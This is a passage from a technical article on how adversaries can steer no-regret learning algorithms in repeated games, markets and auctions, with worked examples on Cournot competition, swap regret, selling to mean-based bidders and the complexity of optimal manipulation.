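# Adversarial manipulation of learning agents in games and markets with limited knowledge of others

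## Learning from one's own payoffs in a shared game

Adversarial manipulation of a learning agent means steering an automated decision-maker by shaping the experience it learns from. Software now sets prices, bids for advertising space, trades securities and picks routes through traffic. Much of this software is a learner, meaning that it acts, records what each action earned, and shifts towards actions that have earned more. An adversary tries to change a learner's behaviour for its own benefit or to the learner's harm. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms of some kind, and many such marketplaces offer ready-made ones to their participants. What a learner earns depends partly on what everyone else does, so an adversary may be able to influence it without touching its code.

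### Two firms and one price

Take two firms that sell the same good. Every day each firm chooses a quantity, x₁ or x₂, and the price falls as total supply rises: price = 10 − 0.05(x₁ + x₂). A unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns

u₁ = x₁(9 − 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂),

and firm 2 earns the mirror image. Economists call this Cournot competition. The demand numbers come from simulations by Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, who capped each firm at one unit. Here the range of quantities is wide enough never to bind, and the outcomes below follow from the formula alone.

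If firm 1 knew x₂, it would set the slope of its profit, 9 − 0.1x₁ − 0.05x₂, to zero, which gives its best response, x₁ = 90 − x₂/2. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own action, so both firms must be best-responding. Solving x = 90 − x/2 gives 60 units each, a price of 4 and a profit of 180 each. If the firms colluded to produce 45 units each, they would each earn 202.5, but either one could then gain by raising its output to 67.5.

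Suppose instead that firm 1 moves first and firm 2 observes its choice and best-responds. Substituting 90 − x₁/2 for x₂ turns firm 1's profit into x₁(4.5 − 0.025x₁), which peaks at x₁ = 90. Firm 2 responds with 45, the price drops to 3.25, and the leader earns 202.5 while the follower earns 101.25. The leader's 202.5 is its Stackelberg value, the best payoff a player can get by committing to a strategy that the other player knows and best-responds to. Firm 1 must be held to its commitment, because once firm 2 has settled on 45, firm 1 would earn more by cutting back to 67.5, and a follower that expected the cut would not have settled on 45.

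Neither firm knows the formula used in this arithmetic. In the market that Lin and colleagues describe, a firm knows its own cost and sees the price, but not the demand constants or the other firm's output. It gets bandit feedback, meaning that it sees only the payoff of the action it took. A firm that makes 50 units while its rival makes 60 learns that 50 units earned 175 that day, but not what 55 would have earned. It may not know that it has a rival.

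### Regret and swap regret

A firm in this position cannot check whether it is at an equilibrium. An analyst holding the full record can check something weaker, namely whether the firm would have done better with some simple alternative. Write aₜ for the learner's action in round t and yₜ for what everyone else did. Regret over T rounds is

Regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, yₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, yₜ),

which is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, Regret/T, tends to zero whatever the others do. Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison. It allows any rule f that replaces each action, wherever the learner played it, with a substitute:

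Swap regret = max_f Σₜ [u(f(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)].

Suppose firm 1 can choose 45, 60 or 75 units, and that over two days its rival produces 30 and then 90.

| Firm 1 produces | Profit when rival makes 30 | Profit when rival makes 90 | Total if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 236.25 | 101.25 | 337.50 |
| 60 | 270.00 | 90.00 | 360.00 |
| 75 | 281.25 | 56.25 | 337.50 |

A firm that played 45 and then 75 earned 292.5. Its regret is 360 − 292.5 = 67.5, and its swap regret is 90, because exchanging the two quantities would have added 45 on each day. A firm that played 75 and then 60 earned 371.25, more than any fixed quantity would have, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is still 11.25, because playing 45 instead of 60 on the second day would have earned that much more. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a no-regret learner with only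 two actions also has vanishing average swap regret, so this gap between the two measures requires at least three actions.

Both formulas hold the rival's record fixed, which is a limitation when the rival reacts. At 60 units each, firm 1 has no regret, because 60 is the best reply to 60. But if firm 1 had made 90 every day, a best-responding rival would have cut its output to 45, and firm 1 would have earned 202.5 a day. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a measure called policy regret that accounts for such reactions. They also report that against some adaptive opponents, any sequence of play that does well by policy regret does badly by the fixed-record standard, and vice versa.

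Deng and colleagues define a family of learners called mean-based. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and σₐ is the total that action a would have earned so far. Over T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if it plays a with probability at most γ whenever σₐ trails some other action's total by more than γT. It is mean-based if this holds for a γ that shrinks to zero as T grows. With T = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, an action whose total is more than 100 below the highest is played with probability at most 1%. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including the softmax rule below. Anyone who can work out the totals can roughly predict the learner's next move, and in some games an opponent can exploit this to earn more than the Stackelberg value.

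### Two learning rules

The obvious way to learn from past payoffs is to play whatever has the highest total so far. Hartline shows how badly this can go: on a sequence of payoffs that alternates just out of step with the learner, the rule earns nothing while either fixed action earns about half the maximum. Any deterministic rule has the same weakness, since an opponent that knows the rule can put a zero on each choice in advance. Some randomness is therefore necessary. Follow-the-regularized-leader adds it by penalising overconfidence:

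1. Keep a running total Uₐ of what each action has earned or would have earned.
2. Choose the probabilities p that maximise η Σₐ pₐUₐ − h(p). Here η is the learning rate, and h is a penalty that grows as p concentrates on few actions.
3. Draw an action from p, collect the payoff, update the totals and repeat.

When the penalty is h(p) = Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ, the solution is the softmax formula, also known as exponential or multiplicative weights:

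pₐ = exp(ηUₐ) / Σ_b exp(ηU_b).

Suppose firm 1 chooses among 45, 60 and 90 units each day while its rival stays at 60. These quantities earn daily profits of 168.75, 180 and 135. Starting from equal totals with η = 0.05, one day of full information moves the probabilities from a third each to 34, 60 and 6 per cent. After five days, the probability of choosing 60 units is 94 per cent. The formula uses only the totals, so a profit from the first day counts as much as one from yesterday.

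Under bandit feedback, the firm cannot fill in the payoff totals for quantities it did not try. Learning algorithms usually handle this by dividing each payoff by the probability of the action that produced it and crediting the untried actions with zero. If firm 1 picks 45 with probability one third and earns 168.75, it credits that quantity with 506.25. Each individual credit is far from the true payoff, but the average over the random draws is correct. Adding a little uniform exploration keeps the probabilities away from zero, which limits the size of any single credit. The resulting algorithm is called Exp3. For k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives upper bounds on average regret of 2√(ln k / T) with full information and 2.63√(k ln k / T) for Exp3. With three quantities and 10,000 days, these are about 2 and 5 per cent of the payoff range, so the increase in the bound from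 missing information is modest with few actions, but it grows as actions are added.

A firm that can choose any quantity at all has no finite menu. It needs the slope of its profit, and it has to get that slope from single numbers. The method that Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, analyse works as follows when the action is one quantity:

1. Start from a base quantity x and fix a small radius δ.
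2. Toss a fair coin to get z = +1 or z = −1, and produce x + δz.
3. Observe the profit û and estimate the slope as v̂ = ûz/δ.
4. Move the base to x + γv̂, where γ is the step size. If this leaves the permitted range, bring it back far enough inside that the next perturbation will also fit.

When the action is a list of d numbers, z is a random direction and the estimate is (d/δ)ûz. The small random change δz is the learner's exploration signal.

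Individual slope estimates can be far from the true slope even when their average is correct. In an example where firm 1's base output is 50, its rival's output is 60 and δ = 5, firm 1 makes 55 units on heads, earns 178.75 and estimates a slope of +35.75. On tails it makes 45, earns 168.75 and estimates −33.75. The average of the two estimates is 1, which is the true slope. The learner sees only one estimate each day, but the errors cancel over many small steps. Shrinking δ to 1 makes the individual estimates worse, around +176 and −174. In general, the variance grows as 1/δ² as δ shrinks, while a larger δ increases the bias, which is of order δ. There is no bias in this example because profit is quadratic.

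Bravo and colleagues argue against trying two quantities and comparing the profits, because the rival would have moved in the meantime and the second trial would take place in a different game. The one-payoff estimate still works when the rival is also experimenting. The rival's coin toss raises or lowers firm 1's profit, but if the two coins are independent, that change is equally likely to accompany either value of z, so it averages out.

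### What learners reach without knowing each other

Without assumptions about the game, low regret only loosely limits how play turns out. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action instead of following the recommendation. It is a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by deviating even after hearing its recommendation. Hartline proves that the record of play has no regret exactly when it forms a coarse correlated equilibrium, and no swap regret exactly when it forms a correlated equilibrium. For example, the record of the firm that played 75 and then 60 meets that firm's condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium but not for a correlated equilibrium.

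Neither concept guarantees a Nash equilibrium, or even that play settles down. In Hartline's variant of rock-paper-scissors, two players who each best-respond to the other's last move cycle through six pairs of actions forever, yet the frequencies of those pairs converge to a correlated equilibrium. Xu and Zhao add that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also computationally intractable in the worst case, even for a central computer with access to every payoff, so no simple learning rule should be expected to find one quickly in every game.

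Stronger results need a condition on the game. Write vᵢ(x) for the slope of player i's payoff in its own action. A game with concave payoffs is strongly monotone if, for some β > 0 and any two joint actions x and x′,

Σᵢ (xᵢ′ − xᵢ)(vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) ≤ −β‖x′ − x‖².

The condition means that the players' slopes together pull play towards a single Nash equilibrium, more strongly the further away it is. If the two firms change their quantities by d₁ and d₂, the left side equals −0.05(d₁² + d₂²) − 0.05(d₁ + d₂)², so the condition holds with β = 0.05, the slope of the demand curve. (Bravo and colleagues write β/2 on the right, so their β for this market is 0.1.) Lin and colleagues show that the class of games that meet this condition also includes auctions that divide a resource in proportion to bids, and price competition between retailers, provided each retailer's price affects its own demand more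 than all the other prices together do.

Bravo and colleagues prove that in such games, if every player follows the perturbed-payoff rule, with steps and radii that shrink at suitable speeds, the quantities actually played converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability 1. The two firms end up at 60 units each and a profit of 180. They need no model of demand and don't even need to know that they are playing a game. Any manipulation can be measured against this outcome, in which both firms follow the rule honestly.

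Convergence may be slow. Under strong monotonicity, Bravo and colleagues bound the expected squared distance from equilibrium after T rounds by a constant times T^(−1/3). Lin and colleagues reach T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, with a rule that adapts the shape of its perturbations to the boundary of the permitted range. No bandit method can improve on the order T^(−1/2), even with a single player. If the bounds were exact, cutting the squared error tenfold would take a thousand times as many rounds at the T^(−1/3) rate and a hundred times as many at the T^(−1/2) rate. A learner that received noisy but unbiased estimates of its payoff's slope would need only ten times as many.

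Lin and colleagues' simulations support this less than their summary suggests. They compared their rule with the older one after 1,000 rounds in 16 Cournot markets of 10 to 100 firms. Their rule came closer to equilibrium in seven of the eight markets with a demand constant of 10, but the older rule came closer in all eight with a constant of 20. Each firm's output was capped at one unit, and in 15 of the 16 markets every firm would still gain by producing more even at the cap. The equilibrium in those markets is therefore for every firm to produce at full capacity, which is a rather different target from an interior point such as 60.

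The faster rule also requires β as an input. In this market, β is the slope of demand, which the firms are assumed not to know. They could use a cautious underestimate, since a game that satisfies the condition for one β satisfies it for any smaller one, but the guarantee would be weaker. The result on convergence with probability 1 does not require β. The assumption of linear demand matters too, because *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) gives a four-firm market with more general demand in which even the plain monotone condition fails.

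Games that are monotone but not strongly monotone are harder. Tatarenko (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games*, notes that a large class of no-regret algorithms may never reach the Nash equilibrium in these games, and constructs one that does so from payoffs alone. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) later gave convergence rates for actual play. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best possible rate with bandit feedback is t^(−1/2) for average play, but for actual play it is t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves t^(−1/2) for actual play, with high probability, by letting each player see the opponent's actions.

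### What an adversary can do and know

The honest outcome of 60 units each depends on three assumptions about conduct. The first is that every player follows a learning rule that converges. The second is that the random perturbations are independent and private. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) treats this condition as a matter of security, whereas earlier work treated it as a technicality. The third is that the learner receives its true payoffs. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when someone corrupts the payoff reports. If a learner also uses market information, such as posted orders or forecasts, that information must be genuine too.

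Xu and Zhao characterise an attacker by its knowledge and its power, where power means how often it can attack successfully. In the table, power has a broader meaning: the part of the learning process that the adversary can reach. An adversary with any of the four powers may have any of the four states of knowledge.

| | Case | In the two-firm market |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Choosing its own play | Firm 2 stops learning and picks quantities for their effect on firm 1's later choices |
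| Power | Seeing exploration | Firm 2 gets a signal of firm 1's coin toss before setting its own quantity |
| Power | Changing payoffs | Someone alters the profit figure that firm 1 records |
| Power | Changing displayed information | Someone posts false orders or forecasts; a firm that reads only its own profit is immune |
| Knowledge | Payoffs only | The adversary can compute the best response 90 − x/2, but not how fast firm 1 will move towards it |
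| Knowledge | Algorithm only | It can predict how firm 1 reacts to a given run of profits, but not which quantities are profitable for firm 1 |
| Knowledge | Both | It can simulate firm 1 ahead of time, up to the random draws |
| Knowledge | Neither | It has to infer both from firm 1's behaviour while the game goes on |

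## Steering a learner by playing against it

Suppose an adversary knows both players' payoffs and the learner's update rule, and influences the learner only through its own moves. (Working out an unknown opponent's payoffs during play is a separate problem.)

The adversary's simplest plan is to pick one strategy and never change it. If firm 2 in the two-firm market makes 90 units every day, a no-regret firm 1 settles on 45, and firm 2 earns its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that this works against any no-regret learner in any finite game where the learner has no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if some mix of the others does at least as well against everything the adversary can play. The adversary plays its Stackelberg strategy, mixed with a little of another strategy that makes the intended reply strictly better than the alternatives. Any other reply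 then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with vanishing average regret can choose other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. The adversary's average payoff can therefore come arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value, V.

In some games, an adversary that changes its strategy partway through can do much better than V.

### A switch halfway through

Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the adversary has two actions and the learner has three. Hartline uses the same game and calls the adversary's actions Up and Down. Each cell lists the adversary's payoff first, and ε is a small positive number.

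| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the adversary commits to playing Up with probability p. If p is below ½, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the adversary loses 2. If p is between ½ and 1/(1+ε), the best reply is Right, and the adversary earns 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. If p is higher, the best reply is Left, and the adversary earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. The adversary would earn 2 by playing Down against Right, but a learner that expects Down more than half the time prefers Mid.

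Now let the two play 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.1. For simplicity, the learner always plays the action with the highest running total. The adversary plays Up for 5,000 rounds and Down for the rest.

| Rounds | Adversary plays | Learner plays | Left's total at end | Mid's total at end | Right's total at end | Adversary earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Up | Left | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | 0 |
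| 5,001–5,500 | Down | Left | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Down | Right | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |

The adversary averages 0.9 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0, and the average approaches 1 as ε shrinks. From round 5,001, the learner's best reply is Mid, but Mid's total includes 5,000 points of losses from the first half, and that total recovers only as the game ends.

Real mean-based learners shift between actions more gradually. If γ = 0.01, the definition restricts the learner only when two totals differ by more than 100. Its choice is therefore partly open for the first 1,000 rounds, about 200 rounds around the move to Right, and the last 100. Even if the learner used this freedom to hurt the adversary as much as possible, the adversary would still average about 0.6. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan earns more than the Stackelberg value against every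 mean-based learner.

The plan depends on the adversary knowing when play will end. If it kept playing Down after round 10,000, Mid would take the lead and the adversary would lose 2 a round. Going back to Up would be no better, because the learner would stay on Right for the 45,000 rounds Left would need to catch up, and the adversary would again lose 2 a round.

### Why vanishing swap regret limits the gain

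The learner in this example earned 500 on Left, lost it after the switch, and then earned nothing on Right. Its total of 0 equals what Mid or Right would have earned if played throughout, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 4,500, because Mid would have earned 1 more in every round in which the learner played Right.

A learner with vanishing swap regret would not have stayed on Right. Hartline describes the standard way to build one, due to Blum and Mansour:

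1. Run a separate no-regret algorithm for each of the k actions. Each one recommends a mix of actions.
2. Find probabilities p that stay the same if the learner first picks algorithm a with probability pₐ and then follows its recommendation.
3. Draw an action from p, and feed each algorithm the round's payoffs multiplied by its own pₐ.

The algorithm attached to Right has an almost empty record when the learner first moves there, so a short run of Down is enough to make the algorithm recommend Mid, whatever happened in the first half of the game.

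Hartline's proof that such a learner limits the adversary to V first groups the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let β_b be the share of rounds in which the learner played b, and let α_b be the adversary's average mix over those rounds. Let ρ_b be the amount per round that the learner would have gained in those rounds by replacing b with the best substitute.

1. If ρ_b = 0, then b is a best reply to α_b. The adversary could have committed to α_b from the start, so its average payoff over these rounds is at most V.
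2. If ρ_b > 0, then b is within ρ_b of a best reply. The most that the adversary can earn from such a mix is the solution of a linear program with ρ_b in a single constraint. It exceeds V by at most Cρ_b, where C depends only on the game.
3. Averaging over all actions gives the adversary at most Σ β_b(V + Cρ_b) = V + Cr, where r is the learner's average swap regret. As r goes to zero, the bound goes to V.

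In the Up/Down game, the learner played Right in 45 per cent of rounds. In each of those rounds it gave up 1 and the adversary earned 2. The adversary's average of 0.9 is twice the learner's average swap regret of 0.45. By the same argument, any no-regret learner with only two actions is protected, since its average swap regret also goes to zero.

The constant C can be very large. Hartline gives a game in which the adversary earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns ε if the adversary plays Up and the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. Right is the learner's better reply whenever the adversary might play Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But the learner loses at most ε by playing Left, and the adversary can gain r/ε from an average swap regret of r. If ε is 0.01 and r is 0.005, the adversary can average 0.5. Hartline's best bound on average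 swap regret, for payoffs between 0 and 1, is 2√(k ln k / T). With two actions, this bound falls to 0.005 only after about 220,000 rounds, or about 25 years of hourly price changes.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove a converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If an algorithm with N actions has total swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an adversary earns R/2 more over T rounds than it would by earning the Stackelberg value V in each round. In ordinary finite games, vanishing average swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient for holding every adversary to V. The converse is a worst-case result, because the proof designs the game to exploit the algorithm's weakness and gives the adversary 2^N actions, which is 1,024 for a learner with ten prices. High swap regret does not show that anyone can exploit the learner in the market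 where it operates.

### Selling to a no-regret bidder

The idea of a mean-based learner comes from work on auctions. Hartline reports that Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg (2018) proved that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract the full surplus, meaning everything the goods are worth to the buyer. That exceeds the monopoly revenue, the most a seller can earn by committing to one pricing rule. *Mean-Based Algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) describes how the seller starts with low prices, which teach the buyer to bid aggressively, and then raises them. The aggressive bid still looks attractive to the buyer because of its past gains.

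Suppose, in a simplified sale, that a seller offers one item a day for 10,000 days. The item is worth 2 to the buyer on 4,000 days and 1 on the other 6,000. The two kinds of day are evenly mixed, and only the buyer knows which is which. The buyer must decide whether to enter the sale before learning the price. It keeps separate running totals for high-value and low-value days, and enters as long as the total for that kind of day favours entering. The seller would raise 10,000 by always charging 1, but only 8,000 by always charging 2, because the buyer would then buy only on high-value days. The monopoly revenue is therefore 10,000. All the items together are worth 14,000 to the buyer.

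Suppose the seller gives the item away for 8,000 days and then charges 10.

- **High-value days:** The free period gives entering a credit of 6,400. Each later entry loses 8, so the credit lasts for all 800 remaining high-value days, and the buyer pays 8,000.
- **Low-value days:** The credit is 4,800 and each later entry loses 9. The buyer gives up after about 533 such days, having paid about 5,330.

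The seller collects about 13,330, or 95 per cent of the full surplus. A longer free period followed by a higher price brings the seller's share closer to 100 per cent. The buyer ends with nothing, whereas a constant price of 1 would have left it with 4,000. A buyer that never risked paying more than the item's value would be safe from this version of the scheme. Deng and colleagues report that Braverman's group also found no-regret strategies that limit the seller to the revenue of the best one-off auction.

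The swap-regret cap seems to fail here because the sale is a Bayesian game, in which a player receives private information, called its type, at random in each round. The buyer has only two actions and has neither regret nor swap regret on either kind of day, yet the seller earns a third more than the Stackelberg value. When the buyer entered, the price averaged 1 on low-value days and 2 on high-value days. Each decision was a best reply to the prices on that kind of day, but no single price would have brought in both amounts.

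The missing regret appears when the rounds are grouped by what the buyer planned to do on both kinds of day. From about day 8,890, it planned to enter only when the value was high, and the price was always 10. Staying out instead would have saved 8 on each of about 444 days, or roughly 3,560 in total. Calculating regret separately for each kind of day hides this, because the free days offset the losses.

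Mansour and colleagues prove that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type does not, in general, limit the adversary to the Stackelberg value of a Bayesian game. They define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, which allows substitutions between whole plans. If a learner's behaviour can be split into plans in several ways, the measure uses the split that gives the least regret. Learners whose average polytope swap regret vanishes do limit the adversary to the Stackelberg value. Whether every learner that achieves this limit must have vanishing polytope swap regret is an open question. They show only that a weaker quantity, linear swap regret, must vanish, and that this alone does not guarantee the limit.

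The stronger guarantee takes a lot of computation. A learner with five actions and ten types has 5¹⁰ plans, nearly 10 million, and the algorithm that Mansour and colleagues propose takes longer as the number of plans grows. They conjecture that the exponential running time is unavoidable. Hartline notes that vanishing swap regret is also too weak for extensive-form games, such as poker, where players move in sequence. A strategy in such a game is again a plan that covers many situations.

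### Manipulation without regret

Durmann and Kleber argue that these results do not imply that a manipulable learner must suffer regret. They analyze the Up/Down game for a general mean-based learner and find that the learner falls short of the best fixed action by at most about (1.5√γ + 2γ)T, a vanishing share of T as γ shrinks. (Their table mislabels the learner's late-phase choice as Left instead of Right, but it uses Right's payoffs, so the result stands.) They conclude that such learners are better described as predictable than as exploitable.

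Durmann and Kleber are right about regret, which was zero in the worked example. But the adversary still averaged 0.9 in a game where commitment would have earned it nothing, so it gained by exploiting the learner. Durmann and Kleber also accept that mean-based learners seem to suffer internal regret, which is similar to swap regret but replaces only one action at a time.

Manipulation does not always leave the learner worse off. In the Up/Down game, the learner earns 0 under manipulation and would also have earned 0 in the Stackelberg outcome. In the sale, the buyer loses 4,000 compared with the monopoly price but has no regret on either kind of day. An auditor who checked only ordinary regret would find nothing wrong in either case, and estimating swap regret from a learner's logs is a separate problem.

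Being mean-based does not guarantee low regret either. Durmann and Kleber construct a mean-based algorithm that makes the wrong choice in almost every round of an alternating sequence. They also prove that a version of Exp3 with suitably declining learning and exploration rates is both mean-based and no-regret under bandit feedback.

### What regret allows in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, ordinary regret does limit how much the adversary can gain. Whatever mix of actions the adversary plays, the learner has some fixed action that would hold it to the value of the game, V, which is the average payoff the adversary can guarantee itself. The learner's total payoff is within its regret of what the best fixed action would have earned, so over T rounds the adversary earns at most VT plus that regret. Anything above VT is the adversary's strategic surplus. Since regret grows more slowly than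 T, the surplus per round must shrink toward zero, but the total can keep growing.

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how an adversary can collect a surplus of the same order as the regret bound when the learner uses follow-the-regularized-leader with full information and a constant learning rate η.

One method is to repeat a max-min strategy, which guarantees the adversary at least V whatever the learner does. The learner doesn't know at first which replies are bad and takes on the order of 1/η rounds to abandon them, during which the adversary earns a surplus over V. This surplus is of order N/η if N of the learner's actions are inferior replies, and zero if all replies are equally good.

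In a simple model of penalty kicks, a goal counts as +1 for the kicker and a save as −1, and the value of the game is 0. An unpredictable kicker gains nothing on average, since the goalkeeper does equally well by diving either way. But if the goalkeeper chooses by the softmax rule with η = 0.01, the kicker can gain by alternating sides. The first kick goes left while the goalkeeper is evenly split, and earns 0 on average. Diving left now has the better record, so the goalkeeper dives left with probability 0.505. The second kick goes right and earns 0.01 on average. The two directions then have equal records again, and the cycle repeats. Over 10,000 kicks, the kicker gains about 50.

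In general, the adversary alternates between two mixed strategies that average to its max-min strategy, so that two equally good replies take turns looking better to the learner. This yields a surplus of order ηT. Lowering the learning rate η makes the learner slower to drop bad actions but also makes it react less to each move. The two effects balance when η is of order 1/√T, the usual choice for keeping regret low, and both methods then yield a surplus of order √T.

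Repeating a max-min strategy works only if the learner has inferior replies. Alternation needs a small enough learning rate and two equally good replies that have different payoffs against at least one action in the adversary's max-min mix. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that random payoff tables allow alternation with high probability, but the surplus they guarantee for an n-by-m table contains a factor of 1/(nm)⁶, which is one trillionth for a ten-by-ten table. The theorem establishes how the surplus grows with T but gives little indication of its size in practice.

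Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, study learners that act on noisy payoff totals and lower their learning rates over time. Under their conditions on the noise and the learning rate, repeating a strategy fixed in advance earns the adversary at most a constant surplus, however long the game lasts. Alternating between strategies still works because the adversary does not have to observe the noise. Errors in the goalkeeper's records change individual dives, but a kick to the left still raises the average probability that the next dive goes left. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t and fresh, mean-zero errors of finite variance, the expected surplus is again of order √T. This result requires that the learner keep using both replies and that the distribution of the noise not change too quickly between rounds.

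Another method exploits the average mix of replies that the learner settles into. Several replies may be equally good against the adversary's max-min strategy, and the learning rule and the noise together determine how often the learner plays each one. If some other adversary strategy does better than V against that mix, the adversary can move towards it, but gradually enough that the learner's behaviour hardly changes. A falling learning rate helps because it makes the learner less sensitive to the accumulated deviations. The method also earns order √T at the usual learning rate, but the adversary needs a good estimate of the learner's long-run average mix.

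Noise can still make the surplus smaller. If the goalkeeper's errors accumulate from round to round and the learning rate falls only as t^(−1/4), the errors eventually outweigh everything else, and the goalkeeper dives almost always to the same side for long stretches. The best surplus from any plan fixed in advance is then of order √T, compared with T^(3/4) for alternation without noise. Ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

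### Finding the best plan

Outside zero-sum games, the adversary has to weigh what each move earns now against how it changes the learner's later choices. Deng and colleagues treat this as a geometric problem for mean-based learners. The learner's running totals are the coordinates of a point, and each adversary mix pushes the point in its own direction. The largest coordinate determines the learner's reply. The halfway switch follows a path that goes out through the region where Left leads, turns back, and crosses into the region where Right leads. The best plan is the path with the highest average payoff. Deng and colleagues conjectured that a path with at most one segment per learner action would be enough, possibly repeated on a growing scale, but they left open how to find it.

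Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a plan that earns within cT of the best one in every game, unless P = NP. This holds for every fixed, deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, even if the algorithm is tailored to that learner. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved a similar result in 2025, but only for multiplicative weights and for adversaries that choose a single action in each round. The new proof also covers adversaries that randomise.

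The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them, and turns each network into a game. For each point, the adversary can raise the total of a matching learner action and then collect a reward while the learner plays it. Each link also has a matching learner action. If the adversary activates two linked points, the action for that link can reach the highest total and cut off the reward. The adversary's total reward therefore depends on how large a set of unlinked points it has found. Randomising does not remove this dependence, because the cumulative weight on each of the adversary's actions still reveals such a set.

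The theorem gives a learner little practical protection. The hard games are specially constructed, their payoffs are exact, and the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. The paper leaves open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easier. The constant c is at most 1/48 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem rules out coming very close to the optimum but not making a large profit. An adversary can compute its Stackelberg strategy efficiently by linear programming, and in the Up/Down game it can beat that strategy with a single switch.

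In zero-sum games, an adversary that can simulate the learner efficiently can easily find a near-optimal plan by playing a best response to the learner's current mixed strategy in each round. This earns at least the game's value V per round, and the total over the whole game is within the learner's regret bound of what the best possible plan would earn.

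## Learning about an unknown opponent, and being deceived by one

So far the adversary has known the learner's payoffs, but a firm in a real market usually knows only its own, and has to infer from a rival's behaviour what the rival wants and how it learns. Deng and colleagues showed that an adversary who knows the learner's payoffs can earn nearly its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that if the adversary knows only that the learner has no regret, no single method works against every such learner.

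### Why low regret reveals too little

Their counterexample has one adversary and two possible learners. The adversary chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the payoff against Left, then against Right.

| Adversary plays | Adversary earns | Learner 1 earns | Learner 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

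Learner 1 does better with Right whatever the adversary plays, so the adversary can do no better than play Bottom and earn 0.1 a round. Learner 2 does best with Left against Top and Right against Bottom, so the adversary should play Top slightly more than half the time and Bottom otherwise. The learner then settles on Left, and the adversary earns nearly 0.5.

Suppose learner 2 always plays Right. An adversary that does well against learner 1 must respond to an unbroken run of Right by playing Bottom in almost every round. It sees the same run from learner 2 and responds the same way, so over 10,000 rounds it earns about 1,000 instead of 5,000. Learner 2 has no regret, because Right is the best reply to Bottom, and it earns 1 per round, twice what it would get if the adversary steered it.

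A test run of Top is inconclusive. Learner 2's regret from always playing Right is the number of Top rounds minus the number of Bottom rounds, or zero if that is negative, so later rounds of Bottom cancel the regret it built up by ignoring the test. To keep its regret low against other opponents, the learner in the proof switches to a standard no-regret rule if the adversary deviates too far from Bottom.

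The proof tailors that trigger to the adversary's own algorithm, so the theorem does not show that ordinary learning software hides its payoffs in this way. Zhang and colleagues also cite Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), whose result suggests that an adversary can learn to steer a learner that keeps its regret low over every long enough stretch of play, because such a learner has to respond to a long test.

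### What the update rule gives away

The adversary needs to know only where the learner's best reply changes, not the payoffs themselves. In the Up/Down game, the best reply changes when the adversary plays Up with probability ½ or 1/(1+ε). Multiplying all the learner's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change these probabilities, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on the adversary's action.

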